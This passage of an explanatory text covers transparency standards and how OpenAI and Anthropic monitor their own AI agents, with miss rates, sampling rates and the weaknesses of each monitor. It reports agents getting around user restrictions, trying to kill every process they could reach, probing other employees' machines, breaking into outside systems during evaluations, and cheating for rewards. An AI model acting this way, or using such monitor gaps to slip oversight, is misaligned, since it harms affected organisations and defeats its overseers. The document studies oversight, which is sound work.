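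The IEEE 7001-2021 standard addresses the wider question of who should be able to find out what about a system. It sets transparency levels from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers in legal proceedings. Engineers can use these levels to specify transparency for a new system or assess it in an existing one.

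For users, the lower levels involve documents and training. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it just did something. For example, a patient at the rehabilitation centre could ask why the robot had refused her a biscuit. At level 4, a user can ask what the system would do in a given situation. The higher levels for investigators require fuller recording, which a black box could provide.

A high score shows that people can find out why a robot acted, but not that it acted well. For example, a robot could clearly explain that it ignored a patient because she was slow to answer. Transparency can also conflict with privacy, because the best record for an investigator would include everything that happened in the patient's bedroom. A clinic has to decide how long to keep such records and who may open them, and the patients should probably have a say.

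### How AI developers monitor their own agents

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of how they supervise agents inside their own companies. Nearly all the figures come from the developers.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes worked around restrictions that earlier models had followed. In one case, the user told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but it also published them on a public website, following the project's instructions. OpenAI paused access. Its existing controls mostly checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but led to something nobody would have approved.

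OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the session and may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions.

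To test the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it replayed, what share of the bad actions the safeguards caught or how often the monitor raises false alarms. It does say that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions.

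For some of the misses, the "low" severity label accurately describes the damage done but understates what the model tried to do. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to shut down on that machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed, though the monitor could not have reported any circumvention it missed.

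The arrangement also leaves the decision to the user, who wants the task finished and may be inclined to think the alarm is false. OpenAI took a different approach for its most capable models after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a multi-stage monitor. Small detectors continuously inspect the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

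When OpenAI's monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Pausing when nobody responds or the teams are unsure is better than relying on a busy person to object. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to be sent, so an agent could continue for an hour. The company estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. Before the change, it hadn't monitored all training runs and other uses of models with tools.

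Anthropic's auto mode acts sooner, checking actions before the agent carries them out. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. For the rest, a language model checks whether the user authorised the action and whether it falls under one of more than 20 kinds of forbidden action, such as destroying data or sending it outside the company. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the verdict.

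A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first has flagged:

| Test | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed among 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its authority | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also misses more real cases. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. People also find it difficult to judge whether a user has agreed to something.

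When the monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would on average reach 20 blocks after 5,000 harmless actions, so a person will sometimes have to take over a very long task even when the agent has done nothing wrong.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested auto mode for Anthropic with artificial attacks, and the classifier's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and files could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160 if the figure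 covers the same three models. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the supervisor, this test is weak evidence of how well the supervisor works.

In July 2026, Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations that an outside organisation had set up wrongly. Anthropic reported that the models were running without the usual classifiers and monitoring. It began reviewing transcripts on July 23 and stopped all such evaluations the same day, but the earliest incidents had happened in April. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

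Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had run. It now uses a real-time classifier in its own evaluations to check for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is reasonable here because nobody depends on a test finishing.

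Human reviewers can also dismiss a monitor's correct warnings. Anthropic's automated checks flagged faulty training environments, including some in which a model could earn rewards by cheating, but reviewers wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers made a different mistake from the testers in the coding study, who had trusted the agent too much. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

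For most other internal use, Anthropic checks records afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, it checks everything in one category of agent traffic, 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of the rest. Automated filters reduce the results to about 50 sequences a week, which researchers read themselves. That is few enough to read carefully, unlike hundreds of requests a day. But if the sampling is random, a task with 100 actions in the 0.2% category has only an 18% chance of having any of them checked. A staff member at METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks testing the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

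The developers' monitors differ most in what follows an alarm:

| Monitor | Immediate response | Who decides next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, long-running model | Pauses the session | The user |
| OpenAI, most capable models | Pages three teams | The teams, who pause the activity unless they can show that the alarm is false |
| Anthropic, auto mode | Blocks the action | The agent at first, then the user after repeated blocks |
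| Anthropic, internal evaluations | Blocks the action and ends the task | The person alerted |
| Anthropic, sampled records | None | Researchers, afterwards |

These monitors check only whether an agent has stayed within its authority and avoided specified harms, most of them to computers and data. None applies a full ethical framework. If a clinic's manager told an agent to send a humiliating letter to a patient who owed money, the agent would be acting within its authority and damaging no data. The model might refuse because of its training, but these monitors would probably not flag the letter.

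Anthropic lets organisations add their own rules to auto mode, including some that no user can override. A clinic could forbid its agents from telling a patient's employer anything about her health, and the supervisor would then enforce a small part of an ethical framework. The published miss rates come from tests involving deleted files and leaked data, so the clinic would have to test for itself how well the classifier recognised a breach of confidence.
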